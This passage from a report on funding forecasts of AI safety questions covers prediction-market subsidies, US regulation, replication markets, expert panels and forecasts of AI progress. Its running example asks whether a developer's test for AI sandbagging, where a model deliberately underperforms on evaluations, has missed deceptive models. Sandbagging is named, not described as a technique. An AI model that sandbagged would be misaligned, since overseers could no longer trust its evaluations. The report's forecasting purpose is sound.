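Brodey concluded that a simple bot suits a fast-moving news story but is a poor way to pay for research on a question that changes slowly. A human trader could instead post large offers at regular intervals and withdraw them when the price was volatile. That would probably have saved much of the $4,391, but it requires paying a trader.

### Mowshowitz's advice

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and professional market maker, starts his advice on subsidies by telling sponsors to write careful rules, pay winners quickly and remove fees, because people hate fees more than they like rewards. If there has to be a fee, he recommends that the person who accepts an offer pay it to the person who posted the offer.

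A sponsor can set the fees on its own market, but on Polymarket the exchange sets them. Value The Markets' *Polymarket Launches Referral Program and Updates Fee Structure* reports a maximum fee of 1.8%. Fees are highest at prices near 50%, where research on a 50% question would earn most of its reward.

Mowshowitz also recommends paying for offers instead of trades. If a sponsor pays for trading volume, people can collect the money by trading with themselves or a friend. This wash trading makes the market look busy but adds no information. Kalshi has nevertheless paid for volume, through a cashback program that began in September 2025 and was due to end in September 2026.

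Mowshowitz likes an obviously dumb market maker for thin markets. For example, it could offer to buy $1,000 of contracts at 48 cents and sell $1,000 at 53. If someone takes 40% of the sell offer, it raises both prices by 40% of the 5-cent gap, to 50 and 55 cents. Everyone can see that the sponsor is willing to lose money, and the loss has a limit. An LMSR does much the same thing with a formula.

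### What the law allows

American law has become much more permissive toward these markets since the pilot. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything illegal under federal or state law. A 2024 proposal would have banned all such contracts, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), but the new rule requires the agency to consider them individually.

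According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC must begin any review within 10 days of a contract's listing, and if it issues no order within 90 days, the contract can normally stay. The agency still expects to reject nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

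The sandbagging question falls outside all five categories. A question on whether terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon would almost certainly fail. Questions about stolen model weights or an AI system attacking a power grid could also face a review, because their outcomes may depend on whether someone commits a crime. A sponsor could ask about an earlier, lawful event instead, such as whether a model will pass a given test of hacking ability.

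A lawful question can still be a bad one for an exchange. *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a guide by the law firm Katten, mentions a CFTC advisory on contracts that are easy to manipulate. The sandbagging question has this problem, since a team could buy Yes and then decide to publish. The people who know most may also be unable to trade. The CFTC has made insider trading in prediction markets an enforcement concern, as an appendix to the April testimony of its chairman, Selig (2026), shows. A developer's employee who knows that the test is broken should get legal advice before trading. Exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026).

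Sponsors should also expect exchanges to monitor the rewards. Willkie's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) says that the CFTC expects exchanges to work out what behavior each reward might encourage and to watch for abuses such as wash trading.

The rules also depend on where people live. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes how several US states are still fighting in court to regulate sports contracts as gambling. In Canada, a settlement before Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal (2025) classed Polymarket's contracts as binary options, which the province prohibits. Researchers in different countries may therefore have no exchange they can all use.

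### Choosing between an exchange and a private market

A private market here means an LMSR that the sponsor runs for people it invites. If invitees would stake their own money, the sponsor needs legal advice first. Giving them the money to stake may be simpler, but that is also worth checking.

- Has an exchange already listed the question? If so, a sponsor can try a few weeks of rewards cheaply. If not, it should ask before spending anything, and expect a no for a technical question with a distant deadline.
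- Who is likely to know the answer? If the sponsor can name ten people, it should invite them to a private market. An exchange is better for finding people the sponsor has never heard of.
- Can those people trade on the exchange, given where they live and whom they work for?
- Could one person decide the outcome? A private market can exclude that person or have them sign an agreement, while a sponsor on an exchange has to rely on the exchange's rules.
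- Will the answer arrive in a single announcement? The sponsor can close a private market beforehand. On an exchange it can only stop paying rewards, and should withdraw any offers of its own.
- Does the price need to be public? Journalists and officials are more likely to notice a price on Polymarket than one on a sponsor's website.
- Would the sponsor rather pay a fixed amount or risk a larger one? Rewards cost the same whether or not anyone learns anything, while the cost of an LMSR depends on how people trade.

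## What subsidized markets on research questions have achieved

Since 2012, researchers have run private markets, mostly on whether a published experiment will give the same result when repeated. These replication markets are the closest precedent for a safety funder, because few people outside a subfield have heard of the findings, nobody needs to hedge against a finding failing to replicate, and the sponsor provides the money traders bet. The markets are also easy to grade, because researchers repeat many similar studies in each project and decide in advance what counts as success.

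Forecasters judging a replication can read the original paper, which often contains strong clues about how reliable its result is. Many AI safety questions are about experiments that nobody has run yet, so forecasters have no such paper.

### Four early projects

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. In each project, researchers first estimated in a survey the chance that each finding would replicate, then traded on the same findings for up to two weeks. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

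The organizers recruited traders through mailing lists, blogs and Twitter, and gave them the original papers and the plans for the replications. A logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) set the prices. Traders in the first project got $100 each to bet with, and those in the other three got $50 (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021, *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes...*). Each set of markets had between 45 and 114 traders.

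If a price of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets got 75 of the 103 outcomes right, or 73%. The average survey answer got 68 right, or 66%, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the survey, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Both methods were too optimistic. The average price was 63% and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets were right about 28 of the 31 failures they predicted, but about a third of the findings they predicted would replicate did not. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of those findings may still be real, because two of the projects used samples that could miss a real but smaller effect. Even so, the sponsor of a market like this should trust a low price more than a high one.

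The prices also settled quickly. About 65% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first hour, and 90% came within a week. Some of the first hour's gain probably came from traders moving prices to match the forecasts they had already given in the survey. A sponsor who runs a survey first could open the market at the survey average and avoid paying for the same forecasts again.

### A free rule that did as well

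A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one a study reports, so a lower p-value means stronger evidence. In the pooled data, 74% of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others.

These percentages correspond to 34 of 46 findings and 16 of 57. Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right 75 times out of 103, the same number as the markets. Applying this rule takes a few minutes and needs no traders. Replication Index's blog post *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) compared the markets with this rule and a related statistical index, and concluded that the statistical forecasts did nearly as well and were much easier to use on thousands of papers.

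The rule only sorts findings into two groups, though, while a market price can distinguish a finding that will probably fail from one that almost certainly will. That is probably why the prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the rule did (0.46). The traders therefore seem to have known something beyond the p-value, but not enough to get more yes-or-no calls right than the rule did.

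A sponsor should look for a similar rule before paying for forecasts. For the sandbagging question, it might be the share of earlier tests of the same kind that someone beat within two years. If the market's forecast is no more accurate than that share, the sponsor could have looked up the share instead of paying for a forecast.

### SCORE's 3,000 papers

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a much larger test, called SCORE. The Defense Department uses social science in its planning and wanted to know which results it could rely on. One team used markets and another used group discussions to estimate the chance that findings from the same 3,000 papers would replicate.

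The first team, Replication Markets, ran monthly rounds of up to 300 claims, with a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. Its call for participants, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), was open to scholars, their students and anyone else interested. Most participants were early- or mid-career academics, according to Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020).

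*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports that 508 people registered for the first round and 218 traded. They made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or about six per claim, compared with an average of 76 per finding in the four earlier projects. Registrations later passed 1,500, but only about 150 people were active.

*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the team's plan for the markets and prizes. Each trader would get 300 points a round to bet through a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The opening price would be 80%, 40% or 30%, depending on the original p-value. Traders would therefore start from a version of the free p-value rule, which makes it hard to say how much they contributed to the final accuracy.

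The team planned a market prize pool of about $9,000 a round, which traders would share in proportion to the points they earned on claims that other researchers later tested. Because the pool was fixed, the sponsor would know its costs in advance, however many points the LMSR lost. Another $160 would go to the four best survey forecasters on each batch of ten claims. The team could pay these prizes every month because it scored the forecasters without waiting for the replications. The prizes come to about $46 per claim, or $138,000 for all 3,000.

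The other team, repliCATS, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, used the IDEA protocol, in which participants estimate privately, discuss the claim in a group and then estimate again. According to the dataset's description, *repliCATS-SCORE*, the team recorded participants' written reasons and tried 38 ways of combining their estimates into one.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications.

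| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Range of AUC | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Median share of outcomes called correctly | 73% | 68% |
| Range of that share | 68–76% | 59–78% |

An AUC of 0.76 means that when one finding replicated and another didn't, the forecasts gave the one that replicated a higher probability about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

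The difference between 73% and 68% is about two papers out of 37, so it is no reason to prefer markets. The AUC figures also have a margin of error of roughly 0.16 in either direction, by a standard formula, if about half of the 37 findings replicated. SCORE's researchers eventually tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them (Tyner and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). A comparison that used more of those papers would be much more informative.

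Another SCORE paper, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026), is less encouraging. It found a median correlation of only 0.23 between predictions and replication results, with a range of −0.10 to 0.47. But this figure combines human and machine forecasts, and *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes the machine forecasts as not consistently effective.

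Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, had thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible, partly because traders in the early projects took part once and never learned from their mistakes (Twardy, 2021, *Predicting replicability: scientists are 73% accurate*). SCORE didn't really test this idea, because the pandemic delayed the replications and its traders couldn't learn from the results either.

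### Forecasts about whole fields

Replication Markets also asked about replication rates for fields and periods. Forecasters expected the rates to differ between fields and to rise over time, according to Gordon's thesis. The 12 questions were cheap, with planned survey and market prizes totaling $5,280.

The replications did not clearly support either expectation. Tyner and colleagues found success rates between 42.5% and 63.1% in six disciplines, but differences that large could be due to chance, and they found no significant trend by year of publication. Some disciplines had fewer than 20 replications, so real differences may still exist. But a funder who had moved money towards a field these forecasts rated as more reliable would have had little evidence that the move helped.

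### The markets that failed

DARPA also sponsored research on how groups behave, including online experiments on what makes a group want to innovate when it faces competition or uncertainty. Viganola and colleagues ran markets on 22 hypotheses from this research before anyone outside the project knew the results. The experiments were new, so traders had no earlier results to examine. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times more likely under it than under a specified alternative.

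The organizers recruited mainly through the Twitter account of Brian Nosek, a psychologist well known for his work on replication. They wanted at least 50 traders, and more than 50 people signed up, but only 39 traded. Most of the traders were academics with doctorates. Each trader had $25 to bet on whether the data would support the hypotheses and another $25 to bet on the effect sizes.

The average market price was 58%, but the data supported only six of the 22 hypotheses. The markets' predictions were correct for 11 hypotheses, while answering no every time would have got 16 right. Calculated from the published forecasts, the Brier scores were 0.27 for the markets and 0.26 for the survey, both slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

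The markets were a little better at ranking the hypotheses, with an AUC of about 0.70 compared with 0.59 for the survey. With only six supported hypotheses, either figure could be due to chance, and the correlation between prices and outcomes was not statistically significant. These results suggest that the markets failed to give usable probabilities, but they don't show that the traders knew nothing.

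The subsidy was tiny. The LMSR had b = 50, which sounds respectable until it is converted into dollars. Each contract paid 100 points and 10,000 points were worth $25, so a contract paid 25 cents and b was really $12.50. The most the market maker could lose on one hypothesis was

$12.50 × ln 2 = $8.66,

or about $191 on all 22. Somebody who discovered that a hypothesis priced at 50% had an 80% chance of success could expect to make $2.41 by trading on it.

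b was so small that a trader who put the whole $25 on one hypothesis could push its price from 50% to 93%, so the closing price depended heavily on who traded last. When Viganola and colleagues averaged prices over the second half of the trading period, the correlation with outcomes rose from 0.31 to 0.48, and the markets became significantly more accurate than the survey. A sponsor with a small market should use an average like this, although Gordon and colleagues found that a similar adjustment made no significant difference in the earlier projects.

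The markets on effect sizes only covered effects between −1 and +1 on a standard scale. Three of the 22 results fell outside that range, including one of 2.57, so no trader could have expressed a correct forecast for them.

Viganola and colleagues couldn't tell whether the poor results came from having too few traders, too few hypotheses or an unfamiliar statistical test. They also noted that traders had no p-value from an original study to use. The last explanation is the most worrying for AI safety, because many of its questions are about experiments nobody has tried. But people can sometimes predict the results of new experiments. In an earlier project that Viganola and colleagues cite, the effect sizes predicted in a survey had a correlation of 0.71 with the results.

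Funders could turn some AI safety questions into replication questions. Liu and colleagues proposed markets on whether running an AI paper's code gives the reported result, whether the method works on different data, and whether the main claim survives both new code and new data. A safety funder could ask, for example, whether a published sandbagging test will catch as many deceptive models when another team tries it on different models. Forecasters would have a paper to read and a result to judge, as they did in the more successful projects.

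### Twenty-eight classic studies

The most recent replication markets covered well-known studies in social psychology and decision-making that students and early-career researchers at the University of Hong Kong were repeating. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues ran 12 markets in December 2019 and 16 in September 2020 (*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, 2026). They recruited traders through mailing lists and social media, gave each $50 to bet with, and paid winnings in Amazon gift cards.

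About half of the people who signed up dropped out before trading. In the first round, 136 signed up, 88 finished the survey and 64 traded. In the second, 88 signed up, 60 finished the survey and 50 traded. A sponsor who wants 50 traders would probably need about 100 sign-ups.

Sixteen of the 28 studies replicated. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than always predicting success would have. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, and survey answers at 0.26. With so few studies, the true correlations could be much higher or lower. The markets' correlation was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, although both rounds used the same method.

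Forecasters were too optimistic again. The average market price was 70% and the average survey answer was about 65%, but 57% of the studies replicated. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets can predict replication results to some extent but are a poor substitute for running the replications.

### What the stakes bought

Viganola et al. and Chandrashekar et al. both report the number of traders and each trader's budget, so readers can calculate the stakes per question.

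| Project | Questions | Traders | Stake per trader | Stakes per question | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 44 | 47, then 45 | $100 | $209 | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 97 | $50 | $269 | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology | 28 | 78 | $50 | $139 | 75% | 67% |
| Studies in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 92 | $50 | $219 | 86% | 86% |
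| New DARPA hypotheses | 22 | 39 | $25 | $44 | 50% | 45–50% |
| 28 classic studies | 28 | 64, then 50 | $50 | $204 | 64% | 64% |

(The accuracy figures for the two psychology projects cover only 40 and 24 questions. The *Science* and *Nature* project had a second group of 114 traders, who forecast an earlier stage of the replications.)

The five replication projects in the table put up about $28,000 in stakes, not counting software and the organizers' time. The markets made seven more correct predictions than the surveys, which works out to about $4,000 in stakes for each additional correct prediction. All seven came from the two psychology projects.

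The number of correct calls is a crude measure, and the markets did better than the surveys on some others. Across the four early projects, the average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.38 for the markets and 0.42 for the surveys, a statistically significant difference. But this measure favors extreme forecasts. Someone who believes an outcome has a 70% chance can expect the smallest average gap by reporting 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they had an advantage whether or not the traders had learned anything.

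Gordon and colleagues also tried using the share of survey respondents who thought a finding would probably replicate, instead of averaging their probabilities. This made the survey forecasts more extreme and cut the gap to 0.39, removing most of the markets' lead without any trading. In the 28-study project, the markets again had a smaller average gap than the survey, but the two methods had similar Brier scores, at 0.22 and 0.24. The Brier score is the better measure for a sponsor comparing the two methods, since it doesn't reward exaggeration.

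A small improvement could still be worth buying for an important decision. The company with the $500,000 review, for example, has an estimate of 20% and a threshold of 25%. A forecast that is right 73% of the time, whatever the true answer, would move its estimate up to about 40% or down to about 8%, and would be worth $111,000. A forecast that is right 66% of the time would be worth $62,000. If markets had this advantage over surveys, the company should be willing to pay a few hundred dollars in stakes to get it.

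The markets' advantage over the surveys may not be real. Chandrashekar and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the improvement justifies the extra cost, and they point out that every project ran the survey first. People who knew they would soon be betting on the same questions may have answered more carefully, which would make the survey look better than it would be on its own. But by the time the markets ran, people had also had an extra week or two to read and think. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest randomizing the order to test whether it matters.

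Who takes part also matters, but perhaps less than a sponsor might expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) asked beginners and more experienced participants to judge 100 claims using structured discussions, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. A sponsor who can't find 50 specialists could therefore try a mixed group, at least for questions whose evidence is in a paper everyone can read.

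Each project mostly paid people to reveal what they already thought. A trader with $50 to spread over 18 studies has less than $3 for each, which might justify skimming a paper but not running an experiment. By the earlier calculation, a market at even odds needs a b of about $10,400 to repay a $2,000 experiment, more than 800 times the b in the failed DARPA markets. None of the projects tested whether a subsidy that large would lead anyone to discover something new.

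### Forecasts of scientific and AI progress

Sponsors have also paid for forecasts about science and technology. George Mason University ran a public site, SciCast, in 2014 and 2015 with funding from IARPA, which pays for research for the US intelligence agencies. Twardy and Hanson worked on it. SciCast used a combined LMSR, so people could also bet on conditional questions. It began without cash rewards and later offered gift cards. The site closed when IARPA's funding ended. Any market with a single sponsor and questions that take years to resolve faces the same risk.

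In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned six questions about AI from the forecasting company Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each. Four were about the best score any AI system would achieve on a given benchmark by mid-2022 and in later years. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each answer, and Hypermind paid them using something close to a proper scoring rule.

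Steinhardt published the first year's results in July 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The prizes were about 25 times the stakes per question in the replication projects, but the mathematics forecast was still far too low. The forecasters overestimated progress only on the last of the four benchmarks, which is the most relevant to safety because it measures how well a system resists attack. Steinhardt still learned from the forecasts, because he had expected even slower progress on the other benchmarks than the forecasters did.

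## Paying a panel of experts or proven forecasters

The sponsor of a market or an open contest doesn't know in advance who will take part. Hiring a panel lets the sponsor choose the forecasters, decide what they read first, and get their reasons along with their probabilities. The sponsor has to pay the panel even if nobody learns anything from its forecasts.

### Choosing and briefing people

The choice of forecasters can matter more than anything the sponsor does later. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned ones, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Most panels won't be chosen for disagreement, so they won't split this badly, but a sponsor who had invited only one of these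 groups would have been badly misled about how much forecasters agree.

The institute has also run a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. To recruit it, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues listed about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, of whom 280 took part (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. At LEAP's response rate, a sponsor who wants 20 experts would need to invite nearly 300, though personal invitations to answer one narrow question should get a higher rate.

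Experts who accept an invitation to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of LEAP's first respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Weighting the answers to match the invitees hardly changed the results, which is reassuring for broad questions. On the sandbagging question, though, the lab employees who decline may be the ones who know whether the test works, and weighting can't supply their missing answers.

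Each panelist then needs the question, its resolution rules and any relevant past figures. A mistake in this briefing can affect every forecast. LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the source study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools because panelists had read it in opposite ways. A sponsor can catch some of these problems by asking two or three outsiders what they think the question means.

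### Two rounds of estimates

Panelists should first write down a probability and their reasons without seeing anyone else's. If the best-known person speaks first, the others may move towards that person's number, leaving the sponsor with fewer independent opinions than it paid for.

Next, the sponsor shares the estimates and reasons, preferably without names, and lets the panelists discuss them. One panelist may know that the developer has just repaired its sandbagging test, and another may have misread the deadline. Everyone then gives a second estimate in private. This is roughly the Delphi method, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their 272 AI experts answered in three rounds, and after each round they saw one another's responses and could revise their own.

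The sponsor shouldn't expect agreement or push for it. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters and rewarded persuasion as well as good forecasts. Their beliefs barely converged. A sponsor can still learn from the written reasons what people disagree about. It's also worth keeping both rounds of estimates, because if everyone moves to the same number without giving new reasons, the panel has probably conformed.

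### Combining the estimates

There are two simple ways to turn the final estimates into one. The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number. The other method averages the log-odds:

L = (1/n) × (ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))),

and converts the result back into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose five panelists put the chance that the developer's test has missed something at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The median is 20%. The average log-odds is −1.217, which corresponds to 23%. The ordinary average of the five probabilities is 29%. The company deciding about the $500,000 review should buy it at any probability above 25%, so it should buy the review if the sponsor uses the ordinary average, but not if the sponsor uses either of the other methods. The sponsor should choose the method before seeing the estimates.

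One careless or dishonest panelist can't move the median far. If the lowest estimate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the median would still be 20%, but the log-odds average would fall from 23% to 12%. An estimate of 0% would make the log-odds average impossible to calculate, so the sponsor needs to set a minimum estimate. But if the panelist who said 0.1% had a good reason, the median leaves out useful information.

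Some forecasting sites also push the combined estimate away from 50%. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forum post, describes a Metaculus formula that does this and gives more weight to people with better records. The idea is that if five people each have a different piece of evidence against something, the five pieces together make a stronger case than any one alone. Multiplying the average log-odds in the example by 1.5 would lower the estimate from 23% to 14%. But if all five people had read the same paper, the adjustment would count its evidence more than once.

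More elaborate methods are hard to choose between. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for combining forecasts submitted by 129 research teams, and its results cast doubt on whether anyone can predict which will work best. Weighting people by their records also requires enough past judgments, and *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* gives a test for whether a sponsor has enough to trust a weighted average over a simple one. A sponsor with a new panel and one question has no past judgments, so I would be wary of anything more complicated than the median or the log-odds average.

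 A panel also doesn't need to be large. If any two panelists' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n estimates multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the error variance by 63% compared with a single forecast, and averaging 277 reduces it by 70%. After the first ten or twenty people, a sponsor gains more by adding someone with different information than by adding another similar forecaster.

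### Four ways to pay

The simplest way to pay a panel is a flat fee. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers panelists $200 for six months in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys, or roughly $10 a project. Panelists paid this way may rush. LEAP, which also pays a fee per survey, excluded anyone who averaged under 15 minutes a survey and under ten words per explanation. This rule removed only two experts, so careless work seems to be rare among experts who agree to take part.

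Hourly pay suits a question that needs research, but it rewards slow work, so the sponsor should set a maximum and ask for notes. LEAP's fees give an idea of the rates. Experts get $166.67 a survey and spend a median of 44 minutes, which is about $227 an hour. Superforecasters get $83.33 and spend 90 minutes, or about $56 an hour. The true rates are probably lower, because the timer stops when people leave the page to look something up.

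An accuracy bonus under a proper scoring rule gives panelists a reason to report what they believe. LEAP pays its panelists accuracy prizes on top of their fees and scores probabilities with the Brier score. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters paid this way were more accurate than forecasters without the incentive.

A single large tournament prize attracts more attention than many small payments, but it can reward exaggeration. Suppose 100 people compete for $5,000 by forecasting ten unrelated questions, and everyone knows that each question has a 70% chance of resolving yes. The person with the best average Brier score wins the whole prize, and anyone who ties shares it. The table shows what one person can expect to win if the other 99 honestly report 70%.

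| Report on every question | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of winning outright | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | None, since everyone ties | $50 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 38% | $1,914 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 15% | $747 |

A forecaster who reports 80% wins if at most two of the ten questions resolve no. If the other 99 also report 80%, someone who reports 90% has a 15% chance of winning outright, worth $747 instead of $50. In a real tournament people already disagree, so a small exaggeration may not be enough to finish first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites Kaggle's annual contest to predict American college basketball results as one where competitors have misreported their beliefs.

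*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If each person's tickets are proportional to 1 minus their Brier score, someone in the example can expect to win about $44 by reporting 100%, compared with $50 by honestly reporting 70%. Honesty now pays better, but only by about $6, so forecasters have little reason to work hard. A lottery also doesn't help if people care more about ranking first than about the money.

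### What LEAP costs

LEAP's first three surveys drew complete answers from 339 experts, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. A new survey of five or six questions goes out roughly once a month. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to support the panel.

The fees and head counts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) give a rough cost per question. Wave 2 had five forecasting questions and one with a written answer. The estimate below divides the fees by five and assumes that everyone received the standard amount.

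| Group | People | Fee each | Total | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 277 | $166.67 | $46,168 | $9,234 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | $83.33 | $4,833 | $967 |
| Public | 1,022 | $8 | $8,176 | $1,635 |
| All | 1,357 | | $59,177 | $11,835 |

This leaves out accuracy prizes, staff, software and recruitment, so the full cost is higher. Twenty-four waves of this size would cost $1.42 million in fees alone, which is more than the grant. (LEAP had another donor and has run slightly less than one wave a month.)

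Most of the money goes to the experts, whose forecasts were usually close to the superforecasters'. A sponsor who only wants a forecast could save a lot by hiring superforecasters instead. LEAP has a reason to pay for more people, since it also compares what different groups believe. But none of the panelists spends long on a question. An expert who spends 44 minutes on six questions has about seven minutes for each, which is enough time to report an opinion but not to investigate.

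### What other panels charge

Few providers publish a price for a commissioned forecast. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Metaculus prepares a tailored proposal for each organization that wants a tournament. It also hires out professional forecasters. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used Metaculus to forecast respiratory disease.

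Prize pools are easier to compare. For a tournament on long-term global trends, Metaculus offered $20,000 for 30 questions, or $667 each, and each question covered five dates up to 100 years away. Metaculus says its regular Metaculus Cup offers $5,000 over four months, with about four new questions a week, which works out to about $70 a question. These figures exclude the cost of writing and resolving the questions. The Cup's questions are also about current events, which people are more willing to forecast for fun.

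Twelve experts working three hours each on the sandbagging question would cost about $8,200 at LEAP's hourly rate. Twelve superforecasters would cost about $2,000. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, so a sponsor should check what AI forecasts cost before paying for either panel.

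### LEAP's forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from LEAP's ninth wave, held in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

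| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts are more useful to a funder than a single figure, because they suggest how much the danger depends on the pace of progress. They don't show how much any policy would reduce that danger. Rapid progress might come with other changes that make a catastrophe more likely, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily lower the risk to the figures for slow progress.

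Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A company wanting to know whether governments would interfere with AI products might well have counted the order, so a sponsor should check that the resolution rules cover the events it cares about.

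### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP is too new to have many resolved questions, but some of its forecasts of AI capabilities already look too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the forecast for 2026 was still much too low.

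In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A sponsor who needs a current estimate on a fast-moving subject has to keep paying the panel to update its forecasts.

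Benchmarks can also change before a question resolves. LEAP's experts expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 75% by 2030. In June 2026 an update fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Under LEAP's existing rules for such changes, the Forecasting Research Institute will arrange a test on the original problems, which include the errors. The institute also revised its report after a dispute over the wording of another LEAP question, about the general speed of AI progress, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

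### Experts against superforecasters

The persuasion tournament provides a better test of accuracy, because 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave in 2022 to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
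| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

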